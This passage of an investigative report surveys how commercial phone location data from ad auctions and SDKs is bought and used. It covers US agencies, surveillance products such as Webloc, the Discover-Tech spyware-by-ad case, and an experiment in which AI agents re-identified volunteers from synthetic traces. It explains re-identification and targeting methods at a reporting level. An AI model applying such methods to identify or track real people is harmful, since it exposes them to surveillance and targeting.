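| netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk, 2024 | 3.6 billion positions, presumably from several million people in Germany | US broker | People whose movements could be reconstructed through the advertising ID |
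| *L'Echo*, 2025 data | About 1 million phones and 100 million positions | Free sample from a US broker | A colleague of the reporter, among others |
| German media, April 2026 | A set that included Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist living in exile in Berlin | Free sample | Mostafa, with her home and other places she visited |

In most of these cases, people were identified by the places they returned to, especially home and work. Identification was also easier when the reporters already knew whom they were looking for. Nicolas Baudoux of *L'Echo* found a colleague in the data. Ingo Dachwitz of netzpolitik.org, who had once let a weather app use his location, found himself in a free sample. DW reported that soldiers at the Ukrainian front recognised their own positions. A reporter who knows someone's address and can ask them whether a trace is theirs has a large advantage over Krumm,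 who had to guess each driver's home and name.

Reporters have also identified people who were not working with them. heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market* lists employees of the European Parliament and the EU's diplomatic service, and a diplomat from a member state, among those exposed by data on people in Brussels. Such people are easier to find than most because their workplaces are known and many have public profiles. The data could reveal visits to clinics, religious buildings and trade union offices.

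The amount of human work is harder to compare. The *Times* reporters wrote that they had "easily traced" the *Washington Post* journalist. Seven journalists are credited with the first German investigation (Meineck, Dachwitz and five colleagues at Bayerischer Rundfunk), but they also had to trace the trade and write about it, so seven is at best an upper limit on how many it took to match phones with people. Neither account fits the estimates that experts gave in 2021 for the Burrill case, which ran from hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions and assumed a search through billions of records for one priest. The Denver group did spend millions, but over several years, on a search for priests across the country. Someone who wants to follow one known person, and happens to find them in a free sample, needs far less money.

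Mostafa's case comes closest to the harm investigators warn about. Strangers have followed and threatened her in Berlin, and she worries that the Egyptian authorities may have used commercial data to find her, though nobody has shown that they did. Jurre van Bergen, a technologist who worked with Amnesty International's Security Lab, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that this kind of tracking, unlike spyware, leaves no trace on the phone. Burrill found out because The Pillar contacted him before it published, but a government following an exile would have no reason to alert them. The small number of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

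### The Gravy Analytics breach

Such archives can also be stolen. In January 2025, news emerged that hackers had taken location data from the broker Gravy Analytics. 404 Media examined the files, linked the data to ad auctions and reported that the apps involved included Candy Crush, Tinder, Grindr, Temple Run, a period tracker called My Period Calendar & Tracker and various news apps. Anyone who wanted names from the stolen records would still have had to match phones with homes and workplaces, as the journalists did, but would not have had to pay a broker or explain the purchase.

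Grindr's presence on the list is awkward for the company, since Bonforte wrote in 2021 that its ad bidding no longer included location data. Both could be true, because an app that withholds GPS still reveals the phone's IP address, which gives a rough position. Eric Silverberg, whose company owns Scruff and Jack'd, told the *Post* that it handles all advertising in-house because ad networks "will always implicitly expose location data". If the positions linked with Grindr in the stolen files came from IP addresses, many of them would be accurate only to a city or a district, but a buyer could still learn that a particular phone had Grindr on it.

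### What bad data does to an identification

People who work with this data tend to be less impressed by it than people who read about it. Joseph Cox of 404 Media told the Committee to Protect Journalists that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning before it is useful. Bonforte cited the head of the location broker X-Mode as admitting that auction data gives poor location data and is particularly bad for following one device over time. Grindr had an interest in repeating that claim, but Cox has reported on the trade for years and has no obvious reason to play down the data's usefulness.

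Gaps in the records matter less than one might expect. The *L'Echo* sample averages 100 positions per phone over two weeks, or about seven a day, though a minority of phones probably supplied most of the records. But even a few accurate positions a day will usually include some from home, and Baudoux could identify people from them. Burrill's records covered only about a year in total, which was enough to identify him.

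Location errors are a bigger problem when the search starts from a place. A few days after its Newark story, The Pillar reported that at least 32 phones had sent data from dating apps inside parts of Vatican City closed to tourists. Vatican City covers less than half a square kilometre in the middle of Rome, so an error of a few hundred metres could place someone at home in Rome inside its walls, and an estimate from an IP address could be off by much more. The number 32 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the positions were measured. Even if every position was correct, the data did not show whether the phones belonged to priests or lay employees, as Steinfels points out.

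The same difficulty affects searches for individuals. Suppose a man who uses a dating app lives next door to a rectory, and location errors put 5% of his night-time positions inside it. With one position recorded a night, his phone would appear to be in the rectory on about nine nights in six months. The Denver group was interested in phones that spent several nights in a rectory, so it might have noticed this one. The other 170 or so nights would show that he lived next door, provided that the broker's data included enough of them. In a patchier file with only a dozen of his nights, two of them misplaced, he could look like an occasional guest or a priest who was often away.

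None of these projects has a published error rate. The public cases are those in which the match succeeded, and neither the newsrooms nor the Denver group has reported how many phones they failed to identify or got wrong. A newspaper can catch a mistake by calling the person before publishing. The Denver group sent its reports to bishops in private, and it had relied on bishops' knowledge to make the matches. A priest who never heard about the report could not object that the phone was somebody else's.

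## What government records and testimony show about purchases

US agencies were buying phone location data years before the Denver group opened. Mike Yeagley, a contractor with a marketing background, helped persuade them to. He is a central figure in *Means of Control* (2024), journalist Byron Tau's book on how US agencies came to rely on commercial data. In *How US Intelligence Agencies Buy And Use Programmatic Data For Surveillance*, an interview on the advertising news site AdExchanger, Yeagley recalled that officials tended not to count data as intelligence unless someone had stolen, hacked or intercepted it. He wanted to show them that marketing data could do work that would otherwise require spending tens of millions of dollars on satellites.

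In 2016 a contractor, almost certainly Yeagley, demonstrated phone tracking to senior officials at Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the US military's most secret missions. Fourteen members of Congress described the demonstration in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) published. The contractor tracked phones from US bases associated with special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for US special forces and their allies. The demonstration made a strong case for buying the data, but it also showed that any other buyer could find the same soldiers. The Denver group later used much the same method on rectories.

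Yeagley's programme for the command was first named Locomotive and later VISR ("Virtual Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance"), according to the writer Jack Poulson, who interviewed Tau. Tau reports in the book that the programme's data, which came from ad exchanges, could at one point be used to track Vladimir Putin's entourage. Yeagley spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on location data, as he discussed in 404 Media's *This Man Bought Phone Location Data from Around the World*.

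The companies that supplied Yeagley did not necessarily know who the customer was. He told AdExchanger that he had described the purpose as detecting audiences, for example for humanitarian work with refugees, and had not linked it to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. He bought data in bulk from auctions and SDKs and did not place ads. An app's data could therefore reach the US military without the developer or even the data company knowing.

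### Purchases by agency

Tau and Hackman (2020) first reported that agencies were using such data for law enforcement inside the US, in *Federal Agencies Use Cellphone Location Data for Immigration Enforcement*. They relied on federal contracts and people familiar with the work. Most of the purchases they found were by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The public learned of the intelligence agencies' purchases mainly from a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022) and from letters to Congress, including one from the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) that CNN quoted. FedScoop (2026) covered testimony by the director of the FBI.

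| Agency | What it bought | Reported use | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A DHS division that creates experimental products | Location data from the company Venntel, from 2017 | Not given | Not given | Contracts, in Tau and Hackman |
| ICE | Venntel licences, 2018 | Smuggling investigations, then identifying immigrants for arrest | $190,000 | Contracts and unnamed sources, in Tau and Hackman |
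| CBP | Three kinds of software, including Venntel, 2019 | Finding phones in remote parts of the border | $1.1 million | Contracts and unnamed sources, in Tau and Hackman |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone location data from around the world, through another agency | Intelligence, with special approval to search US phones | Not given | Paper sent to Congress in January 2021, in ODNI |
| NSA | Records of internet traffic | Not given | Not given | Director's letter of December 2023, in CNN |
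| FBI | "Commercially available information" | Law enforcement | Not given | Testimony of March 2026, in FedScoop |

Only two rows have a price, and the CBP figure also covers software other than Venntel's. Venntel is a small Virginia company that shares executives and patents with Gravy Analytics, the broker whose files hackers stole. It bought its data from marketing companies.

ICE first gave the data to criminal investigators working on human and drug smuggling, and later shared it with its deportation arm. An ICE spokesman told Tau and Hackman that the agency "generally" does not use location data for routine deportations.

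Contracts do not show all the data that agencies have. CBP also held accounts for Locate X, a Babel Street product, according to records that EPIC obtained. Locate X uses a phone's advertising ID to build a history of its positions over months or years, usually from apps and auctions. The terms of service barred customers from disclosing that the product existed, according to *The Wall Street Journal Features Center for Cyber Innovation Research*, an article by Tau reposted on a Mississippi State University site. ODNI's advisers noted that when an agency hires a company for a service, the contract may not reveal that the company uses purchased data to provide it.

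### The CBP document

The document that 404 Media published in March 2026 is a privacy threshold analysis, a form that describes a new system so the DHS Privacy Office can decide whether it needs a full privacy assessment. In it, CBP described a pilot that ran from 2019 to 2021. According to Gizmodo, the agency wanted to use location data tied to advertising IDs for "targeting, vetting, analysis, and illicit network discovery processes".

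404 Media presented the form as the first proof that CBP had tracked phones with data from the online advertising industry. But CBP had apparently released a redacted copy, in a file dated October 2023, to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that had sued for purchase records. The admission seems to have gone unreported for more than two years.

In DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2022), CBP says it got location data directly from one provider and indirectly through two other commercial platforms with access to the same data. It says SDKs in tens of thousands of apps recorded some of the locations, and the others came from real-time bidding (RTB) auctions: "RTB-sourced location data is recorded when an advertisement is served."

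In that sentence, an agency confirms in writing what Tau and Hackman had learned from unnamed sources. The sentence is not quite accurate, because a company can record a phone's position from a bid request even when no ad is served. The released text does not give the share of the data that came from auctions.

CBP included several reassurances in the form:

- The data came only from devices and apps that had opted in to sharing location, and only while a device was in use.
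- None of it came from phone networks or phone makers.
- The provider filtered out duplicate, inaccurate and fraudulent records.
- Real-time tracking was not possible.
- The provider replaced each advertising ID with a hashed one, a scrambled substitute that it called the Provider ID.

The claim that idle phones sent nothing is doubtful for SDKs, which can record location in the background. The filtering improved on the raw data but cannot have removed every error, and CBP gives no accuracy figure in the released text.

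The hashed ID protected people least. If a phone's hashed ID stays the same across records, its locations still form a trail that can reveal the owner. Two of the platforms also offered an enhanced version that let users search by the original advertising ID, so an analyst who had learned someone's ID elsewhere could look up that phone directly. One of the platforms may have been Locate X, which had a premium version with additional metadata, according to EPIC.

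The Privacy Office concluded that CBP needed to do a full assessment. It told the agency to explain how an advertising ID became linked to a person during analysis, and how staff searched for IDs they had already identified outside the platforms. In 2020 a CBP spokesman had told Tau and Hackman that the data did not include the user's identity, which can be true even though analysts could add it themselves.

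### The audit and ICE's request for "Ad Tech" data

CBP published the assessment in August 2024, more than five years after it started using the data. CBP (2024) described an evaluation by "a small number of users" that ran from December 2018 to September 2023, more than two years after the pilot ended. CBP said it had stopped buying data but was still using what it had kept, and that it would publish a new assessment before buying again. *CBP’s retrospective commercial telemetry assessment* (2026) notes that CBP did not name a vendor, product, contract or amount.

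The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service broke DHS privacy policy and the E-Government Act by buying and using the data without approved privacy assessments. CBP's evaluation ended ten days before the report's date. According to heise online's *US border protection used online advertising data for mobile phone surveillance*, a CBP official allegedly used the system to monitor colleagues without an official reason.

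heise online describes the auditors as finding that the agencies had used the data illegally. That is broader than the official summary, in which the breach was the missing assessments and policies. The auditors made eight recommendations. One of them, a department-wide policy on such data, was still open in September 2026.

ICE has since made more purchases, including Webloc, a product that can find the phones in an entire neighbourhood. 404 Media reported in March 2026 that ICE had also said in public procurement documents that it was interested in more "Ad Tech" data for its investigations. In 2020, by contrast, DHS and its agencies had refused to discuss details of how they used such data. Around 70 members of Congress asked the inspector general for a new investigation. ICE had been due to answer questions from Congress about Webloc, but the session was cancelled the day before without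 explanation.

### The intelligence agencies and the military

In January 2022, advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) finished a report on commercially available information (CAI), the government's term for data that anyone can buy. The government released a declassified version in June 2023. The report lists software development kits (SDKs) and technology associated with real-time bidding (RTB) among the sources of CAI. The advisers found that the 18 intelligence agencies did not know how much CAI they were buying. An attempt to survey the agencies in early 2021 had not produced reliable results, so the advisers worked from samples.

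The advisers' clearest example of buying location data comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which funded another agency's purchase of data from smartphones around the world. The vendor did not mark which positions were in the US, so the Defense Intelligence Agency sorted those into a separate database. Analysts could search it only with approval from the agency's lawyers, its oversight office and its senior leaders. They received permission five times in two and a half years, though each permission could have covered one phone or thousands.

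Other military purchases are less well documented. Senator Ron Wyden's office cites press reports from 2021 that the Pentagon was buying location data from Muslim prayer apps and dating apps.

ODNI's advisers also describe uses other than tracking people. Location data can help the government check that a foreign surveillance target is outside the US, as the law requires. Purchased data can help agencies develop cover identities for secret operations and train AI models.

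The NSA has bought a different kind of data. In his letter to Wyden, the agency's director, Paul Nakasone, described it as netflow data, the technical records that devices generate as they use the internet. The records do not include the content of communications, but some concern traffic entirely within the US. They can reveal which websites people visit and what apps they use, according to *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans’ Internet Browsing Records* (2024), a press release from the senator's office. Nakasone wrote that the NSA does not buy Americans' phone location data, so his letter is not evidence that the agency uses auction data.

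### The FBI's answers in 2023 and 2026

FBI directors have given Congress two different answers about buying location data. In 2023 Christopher Wray testified that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising, but had done so in the past. Wyden reminded Wray's successor, Kash Patel, of that statement at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 18 March 2026. Mackey reports in *Kash Patel Admits Under Oath FBI Is Buying Location Data on Americans* that Wyden asked whether that was still true and whether Patel would commit to not buying Americans' location data.

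Patel did not make that commitment. He said the FBI "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information in ways consistent with the Constitution and federal privacy law. The Washington Times (2026) reported this as a reversal of Wray's position, a natural reading because the question was about location data. But Patel's term was much broader than Wyden's. Commercially available information also includes property records and social media feeds, and ODNI's advisers had already listed an FBI contract for social media alerts. Wray's denial was narrow, and might not have covered location data from an SDK unrelated to advertising.

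The FBI has probably resumed buying location data, or at least no longer rules out doing so. Patel's quoted answers do not show which product the bureau bought, how much it spent, or whether any of the data came from auctions.

### The agencies' reasons and results

The agencies' main argument is that the data is already on the market. They told ODNI's advisers that buying it can cost less and carry less risk than clandestine collection, and that they would be at a serious disadvantage if foreign rivals could use it and they could not. According to The Washington Times' summary, Senator Tom Cotton defended the FBI's purchases as "fair game". Government lawyers had approved the DHS programmes, concluding that a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on phone companies' location records did not apply.

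ODNI's advisers had "no doubt" that the data was valuable, but they rejected the idea that being for sale made it harmless. They wrote that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry a tracking device, yet smartphones have had that effect without government involvement. They also warned that staff could misuse purchased data, because officials had used other intelligence records to spy on romantic partners. The CBP official who allegedly monitored colleagues would be an example of such misuse.

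There is much less public evidence of results. The advisers asked the agencies for unclassified examples and printed two. In one, the NSA used commercial data to find 49 more internet addresses associated with a hacking tool. The other described using the data to study how populations move after natural disasters or during epidemics. Neither involved following an individual, though the agencies may have had better examples that they could not release.

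Yeagley told AdExchanger that terrorists had stopped using mobile phones, but their wives, children and drivers had not. He said that when phones already seen at one safe house appeared together at a new location, analysts concluded it was the next safe house. This is plausible, and the method works even if much of the data is missing, because the analysts already know which phones to look for. But Yeagley had promoted the method for years, and he gave no names or dates that anyone could check.

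The only arrest described in any detail is from 2018. People familiar with the operation told Tau and Hackman that phone data had revealed movement through a tunnel under the Mexican border that ended in a closed Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in San Luis, Arizona. The data contributed to the arrest of the restaurant's owner, who pleaded guilty. In their records, the police attributed the case to a routine traffic stop and did not mention phone data. If the unnamed sources are right, court and police files will miss cases in which the data helped, and defendants will not learn that it was used.

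Patel told the Senate committee that the FBI's purchases had produced "valuable intelligence". Neither the FBI nor any of the other agencies appears to have published how many leads or arrests the data produced, or how often the data led them to the wrong person.

### Reports of adversaries tracking US troops

The risk that the cement factory demonstration had exposed came up again in 2026, during the war between the US and Iran. On 14 April, US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, answered four questions from Congress. It said it had received "multiple threat reports" that adversaries had used commercial location data "to target or surveil" US personnel. Senator Ron Wyden's office published the answers with the lawmakers' letter on 28 May.

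The lawmakers called this the first time the Pentagon had confirmed such use in an active war zone. They went further than Central Command by writing that adversaries "are exploiting" the data to target troops. Central Command confirmed that it had received reports and passed them to the staff who protect its forces. It did not name the adversary, identify the seller or say that an attack had relied on the data. The phrase "target or surveil" covers anything from choosing where to aim a missile to watching a base. The lawmakers said the Pentagon had not yet provided the further information they had requested.

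Researcher Justin Sherman considers it the first known case of its kind. He had earlier told a Senate committee in written testimony that China and Russia were investing in ways to exploit this kind of weakness (Sherman, 2025). In *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026), he suggests that the data probably consisted of phone positions and identifiers from advertising technology, data sellers or other systems. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that any of it came from ad auctions.

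Journalists had already shown that such tracking was possible. In 2024 they used a broker's free sample to find 12,313 devices at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany. The sample was apparently the same data that netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk had received. About one in 900 devices in the sample appeared at or near these sites, and some presumably belonged to neighbours, contractors or visitors rather than troops. The broker, Datastream Group of Florida, told Wyden's office that the data came from a Lithuanian advertising firm, Eskimi. 404 Media's *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel* reports that Eskimi denied any involvement.

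Central Command's other answers were about its own precautions. Troops in the region could have personal phones, subject to limits on location features that became stricter when the command went to its highest alert level on 28 February 2026. Asked whether every government phone had its advertising ID disabled, Central Command answered "Yes", but went on to say that personalised advertising was off while a separate setting for ad targeting information was still on and could be changed by users. The lawmakers concluded that the ID was still active, even though the NSA recommends disabling it.

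The lawmakers asked the Pentagon to turn off the advertising ID on all its phones and to require troops to do the same on personal phones they take overseas. They also asked what it was doing to find its own personnel in the location data it buys, so that it could identify the brokers selling data on their movements.

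## What vendor documents and technical tracing show about the products

Government records rarely explain how these products work or where their data comes from. Researchers have worked this out from sales documents, contracts and the servers the products run on. The best-documented product is Webloc, which ICE licensed in 2025. Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli company, introduced it in 2020 and merged with Penlink, a Nebraska surveillance vendor, in 2023. Penlink now sells Webloc, usually as an add-on to Tangles, a tool for searching social media and the rest of the web.

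### How Citizen Lab studied Webloc

Citizen Lab worked mainly from documents rather than the product. The most detailed is a leaked proposal from February 2021, in which a Mexican reseller offered Webloc to El Salvador's national police. The researchers compared it with a technical specification in Vietnamese, US contract documents, release notes from 2022 and a Penlink brochure in Portuguese. They also sent 96 freedom of information requests to authorities in 14 European countries and to six EU bodies, and they mapped servers linked to Cobwebs. Szabolcs Panyi, a Hungarian journalist who writes for the investigative outlet VSquare, supplied the findings on Hungary.

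Citizen Lab's summary describes a system that covers up to 500 million devices and goes back as far as three years. The main claims come from different documents:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 500 million devices worldwide | The reseller's proposal, 2021 |
| New data every 4 to 24 hours | The proposal and the Vietnamese specification, both 2021 |
| Three years of history | A contract document for a US law enforcement agency, 2023 |
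| Advertising IDs, GPS and Wi-Fi positions, apps, age, gender and interests | The proposal, the specification and a US Navy document, all 2021 |
| Locations estimated from IP addresses | A later document that the journalist Joseph Cox discussed |

No single document describes three years of history for 500 million devices. The 500 million figure includes every device the system recorded at least once in a month, and one sighting a month reveals little about a person. Citizen Lab could not assess Webloc's current coverage or accuracy.

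According to the documents, a Webloc user can look up a known device, list the devices seen in an area, or find those that appeared in two places. The system also estimates where a device's owner lives and works. Webloc's data is hours old, so it is slower than the ad buying that Vines studied, but it can search past records.

### What the sales documents can prove

A sales document is good evidence of what a company offered, to whom and when. The Webloc documents are more convincing than most because they list largely the same functions, even though sellers wrote them for customers in different countries. The screens in the Salvadoran proposal also look almost identical to those in other sources.

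The screens in the proposal are poor evidence of how well the product works, since the seller chose the examples. One shows a man in Abu Dhabi with 81 GPS positions and 110 Wi-Fi positions from five days, or about 38 a day. Phones in the free sample that *L'Echo* received averaged about seven a day. The figure of 38 is also hard to interpret, because a graph on the same screen apparently peaks at 12 a day. Another screen lists 1,433 records from parts of Italy and Romania, in which the system found two devices that had been in both countries. Citizen Lab reports no error rate from any of the documents, so a buyer could not have known how often such matches were wrong.

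Descriptions of Webloc also vary with the audience. The reseller told the Salvadoran police that Webloc's purpose was to identify the person behind a device. When asked about it, the Los Angeles police said they used "commercially available anonymized data".

### Penlink's reply

Citizen Lab sent Penlink a summary of its findings and published the company's answer in full. These are the main points of disagreement:

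| Point | Citizen Lab's evidence | Penlink's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Personal profiles | The 2021 documents list age, gender, interests and whether someone is a parent | Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers |
| Source of the data | The 2021 documents show features of both SDK and auction data | Its suppliers collect the data through SDKs |
| Consent | People's consent to an app's data use is unlikely to cover government surveillance under EU law | Its suppliers obtain users' consent |
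| Sensitive places | Citizen Lab could not check whether filtering works | Its suppliers filter these places out |
| Countries and products | Servers in at least 21 countries, including login pages for an older Cobwebs product | The findings include countries where it does no business and products that no longer exist |
| Age of the evidence | A brochure from 2025 confirms the basic functions | The findings describe practices it has not engaged in since acquiring Cobwebs |

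Penlink has a fair point about the age of the evidence, because the most detailed documents predate the merger. It may well have removed the profiles since then. The 2025 brochure advertises "demographic insights", but a company could infer those from where people spend their time. The denial about profiles is specific, so a recent customer document could show whether it is true. But no one can check Penlink's complaint about countries and products, because the company did not name any.

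Penlink's statement about its customers is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In July 2026 it told the Committee to Protect Journalists that it vets buyers outside the US and refuses countries and organisations "with a history of disregard for civil liberties". Yet Panyi found that a Hungarian state security service had bought six Webloc licences through a broker in March 2026. Hungary's government had earlier used the spyware Pegasus against journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. El Salvador's purchase is weaker evidence against Penlink's statement, since Cobwebs made that sale before the merger.

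### Why the data source remains unresolved

In 2021 Webloc could display the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Bid requests do not contain these names, so at least some of the data probably came from SDKs. Webloc also displayed audience segments, which often come from auctions but might also come from an SDK.

Citizen Lab therefore could not say whether Penlink now relies on SDKs, auctions or both. The company's data sources have almost certainly changed since 2021, partly because apps and platforms have repeatedly cut off brokers. In its reply, Penlink mentioned only SDKs. When the Committee to Protect Journalists asked directly about auction data, the company repeated its statement about SDKs and consent instead of answering.

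An evasive answer is weak evidence that Penlink uses auction data. Like other buyers of merged data, the company might not know whether its data comes from auctions, and even a truthful statement might reflect only what its suppliers have told it. Supplier contracts and raw records marked with the source of each position would help settle the question, but neither is public.

### Who bought Webloc and what they did with it

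The evidence for US customers is strong because it includes contracts and invoices. ICE bought licences for Tangles and Webloc worth up to $2.3 million for the year from September 2025. The Navy's intelligence office and an Army command bought Webloc in 2021 and 2022. Other customers have included the Texas Department of Public Safety, West Virginia's homeland security department, and police in Los Angeles, Dallas, Baltimore County, Durham and Tucson. El Salvador's national police spent $680,000 on a contract for Webloc, Tangles and a tool for managing fake online accounts, and used the products from January 2021 until at least January 2022.

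The Hungarian case rests on leaked documents, only some of which Citizen Lab reviewed, and on anonymous sources. Panyi reports that the domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022. Citizen Lab's server mapping offers some support. It found five host names containing letters that may stand for Webloc, one of which pointed to a server in Hungary from February 2022 to January 2026. The researchers had only medium confidence in that interpretation, and a server's location doesn't show who uses it. In March 2026 the service also bought almost two dozen licences for CoAnalyst, Penlink's generative AI investigation product.

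Agencies that buy a licence may not use it much. An analyst in Pinal County, Arizona, had used the tools only a few times, although the sheriff's office spent about $90,000. The Los Angeles police, by contrast, ran 136 queries in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, but their figures do not separate Webloc from Tangles.

The Tucson police give the clearest account of an investigation. They bought the system for sex trafficking cases and then used it on a series of thefts involving thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. They searched for phones near several of the crimes and found an apartment that the phones kept returning to afterwards. The result is plausible, since few innocent people would be near every theft. But the account comes from a report the police sent to the state with a request for reimbursement, so they had reason to choose cases that went well. They also used the system to monitor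 protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited.

Court records have not helped verify what the products do. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to a case in which court records mentioned Tangles. The tools may rarely produce evidence, or the police may not disclose their use, as people familiar with the Arizona tunnel case suggested.

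None of the agencies that received freedom of information requests confirmed using Webloc. Of the 44 British police forces that answered, five said they held no relevant information and 39 would neither confirm nor deny it. Citizen Lab suggests that some of the 39 may have access. This inference is weak because a national police unit had given forces a standard response, which a force without Webloc could also have used. The Home Office's answer is stronger evidence of access, because it said it had no products from five competing vendors but would neither confirm nor deny having Webloc. Europol acknowledged holding documents about Tangles and Webloc but refused to release them, so they could concern anything from a purchase to a sales offer.

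### Which other companies bid in auctions themselves

*Le Monde* reported in 2025 that more than a dozen companies sell tools of this kind, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. An ad exchange can directly cut off a vendor that bids in its auctions, but it may not know about one that buys the data from a broker.

Patternz is the clearest older example of a product whose maker took part in auctions. Johnny Ryan and Wolfie Christl described it in their 2023 reports for ICCL. Its Israeli maker is the surveillance firm with its own DSP that EPIC and ICCL Enforce mention in their complaint about Google. ICCL put the product's reach at five billion people. That would be nearly everyone with internet access, so the figure more likely counts device IDs, and one person may have had several. Google cut off the company behind the DSP in 2024, after 404 Media reported on Patternz.

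Echo, from the Israeli company Rayzone, probably also drew on auction data. *Forbes* reported in 2020 that Rayzone had links to an ad-buying business, but the report relied partly on unnamed sources, so the evidence is weaker than for Patternz.

Fog Reveal and Locate X, by contrast, appear to have relied on data their sellers bought. Fog Data Science, a Virginia company, offered Fog Reveal to local police for less than $10,000 a year and claimed to have billions of data points from more than 250 million devices. Police records that EFF obtained in 2022 suggest that Venntel was its supplier. Venntel reportedly also supplied Babel Street, the company behind Locate X. Two products can therefore have largely the same data, so an agency that checks one against the other may not be getting independent confirmation.

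Locate X is also unusual because outsiders have used it. In 2024 an investigator for the privacy company Atlas obtained a trial, and 404 Media and other outlets reported that the tool showed a phone's journey to an abortion clinic in another state. This is better evidence of what the product can do than any brochure, though it is again a single, chosen example.

### SHADOW-EARTH-79 and Discover-Tech

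SHADOW-EARTH-79 is TrendAI's name for the bidder that won an unusual share of ads shown to Starlink users. The researchers used advertising data from TrendAI's own telemetry, according to Satter (2026), *Exclusive-Alleged Israeli spy company heavily targeted Starlink users, sources say*. The bidder ranked first on Starlink traffic in more than 100 countries, including some that ban or restrict Starlink.

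That ranking may be less impressive than it sounds. VPNLab's *Ad firm suspected of tracking Starlink users* (2026) reports that the bidder won 66,208 ads on Starlink connections, 12.9% of the total, so TrendAI's data must have contained only about 513,000 such ads. They were spread over more than 100 countries, an average of at most about 5,000 each. Some countries presumably had far fewer, and a few dozen wins might have been enough for first place there.

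The accounts also differ on what the 2.6% baseline measures. Rijo writes that the bidder reached Starlink users far more often than its normal habits would explain, which suggests that the baseline is the bidder's own share elsewhere. VPNLab treats it as the share of an average bidder. If Rijo is right, the bidder was clearly favouring Starlink users, but if the baseline is an average, it might simply be a large bidder everywhere, and there would be much weaker evidence that it singled them out.

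Satter's six sources identified the bidder as Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presents itself as a DSP operator. Five of the six said TrendAI had considered naming the company but dropped the idea after executives raised legal concerns. TrendAI did not directly explain the omission but said its approach to attribution was meant to reduce mistakes. Discover-Tech did not respond to Reuters.

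On the day TrendAI published its research, Citizen Lab named Discover-Tech in a separate investigation. The evidence in Rijo (2026), *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, includes bidding records that Discover-Tech had left readable on a server. They show that it bid on 3.77 billion chances to show an ad in four months, across almost 200,000 apps and sites. Because these records come from a working system rather than a sales document, they leave little doubt that Discover-Tech took part in auctions itself, but they do not show whom it meant to spy on.

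The website ThreatNotify analyzed a sample of the records in *discover-tech ADINT* and warns that a network's presence in the log does not prove that anyone targeted it. Each daily extract stops at 15,000 to 20,000 records, while the full log averages about 30 million a day. ThreatNotify also says that Discover-Tech ran ordinary, lawful ads, whereas Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) reports no evidence of legitimate advertising. Both descriptions might fit the same ads, since an ad for a real product can also serve as cover.

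Google and IAB Europe, a trade body for digital advertising, had listed Discover-Tech as a vendor since 2020. They removed it in early October 2026, and Comcast's ad-buying platform also dropped it.

### Spyware delivered through ads

Vines's ads were still images, but many ads contain code that runs in the app or browser when they appear. A spyware company can use this code to send a chosen device to a server that tries to infect it. Intellexa, a spyware vendor, developed such a product, called Aladdin, and *Haaretz* reported that at least two other Israeli firms had similar ones. When the Committee to Protect Journalists published its account in August 2026, no one had publicly reported a confirmed infection. Yeagley, the military contractor, told the committee he considered it "low probability" that merely displaying an ad would infect a device.

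On 15 October 2026, Citizen Lab reported the first confirmed infections. It found with high confidence that ads bought through Discover-Tech had infected devices at the news network Al Jazeera with spyware from Candiru, an Israeli-founded company. The targets did not have to click on anything.

The technical evidence about Discover-Tech is much stronger than vendor marketing. Al Jazeera's network logs repeatedly showed devices contacting Discover-Tech's domains and then two of Candiru's servers, and the researchers recovered a spyware file from one compromised device. They also inspected source code that Discover-Tech had left exposed for Controlium, its platform for spyware companies. Their claims about the company's wider business rely more on inference, including that its main purpose was to connect spyware vendors with ad auctions and that particular Controlium users were Candiru staff.

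News reports have been unclear about the number of victims. Rijo's headline describes a "45-device spyware attack", but EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) notes that 45 is the minimum number of Al Jazeera devices targeted in 2024 and 2025, not the number infected.

Citizen Lab also found that Discover-Tech's shareholders from 2020 to 2026 included a company linked to a woman who had managed Intellexa's corporate network. This connects the people behind the two businesses but does not show that Aladdin's ads ran through Discover-Tech.

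## Experiments in which AI agents name people from anonymous data

Products like Webloc can show where a phone is at night, but someone still has to work out whose phone it is. The Pillar and the Denver group did this with addresses, personal contacts and inside knowledge, and some reporters started by looking for a colleague. In 2026 several research teams tested how much of this work AI agents could do without help.

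### Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland

Only one of these experiments started from location data. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the team use their home and work addresses. The researchers generated three weeks of positions for each volunteer instead of collecting real movements. They placed nights around the real home and working hours around the real workplace, and added location errors, gaps and stops at invented places. To make the traces realistic, they studied a file from a commercial broker, without identifying anyone in it.

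The agents received one trace at a time and could use only free material on the public web. They could not set up fake accounts or deceive anyone, and no one helped them during a run. The researchers also searched the web for each volunteer themselves, to see whether public sources could link the addresses to one name, only to a household, or to neither.

| What public sources allowed | Volunteers | Agents gave one name | Agents gave a household | Agents gave no answer |
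|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 25 | 18, all correct | 2, both correct | 5 |
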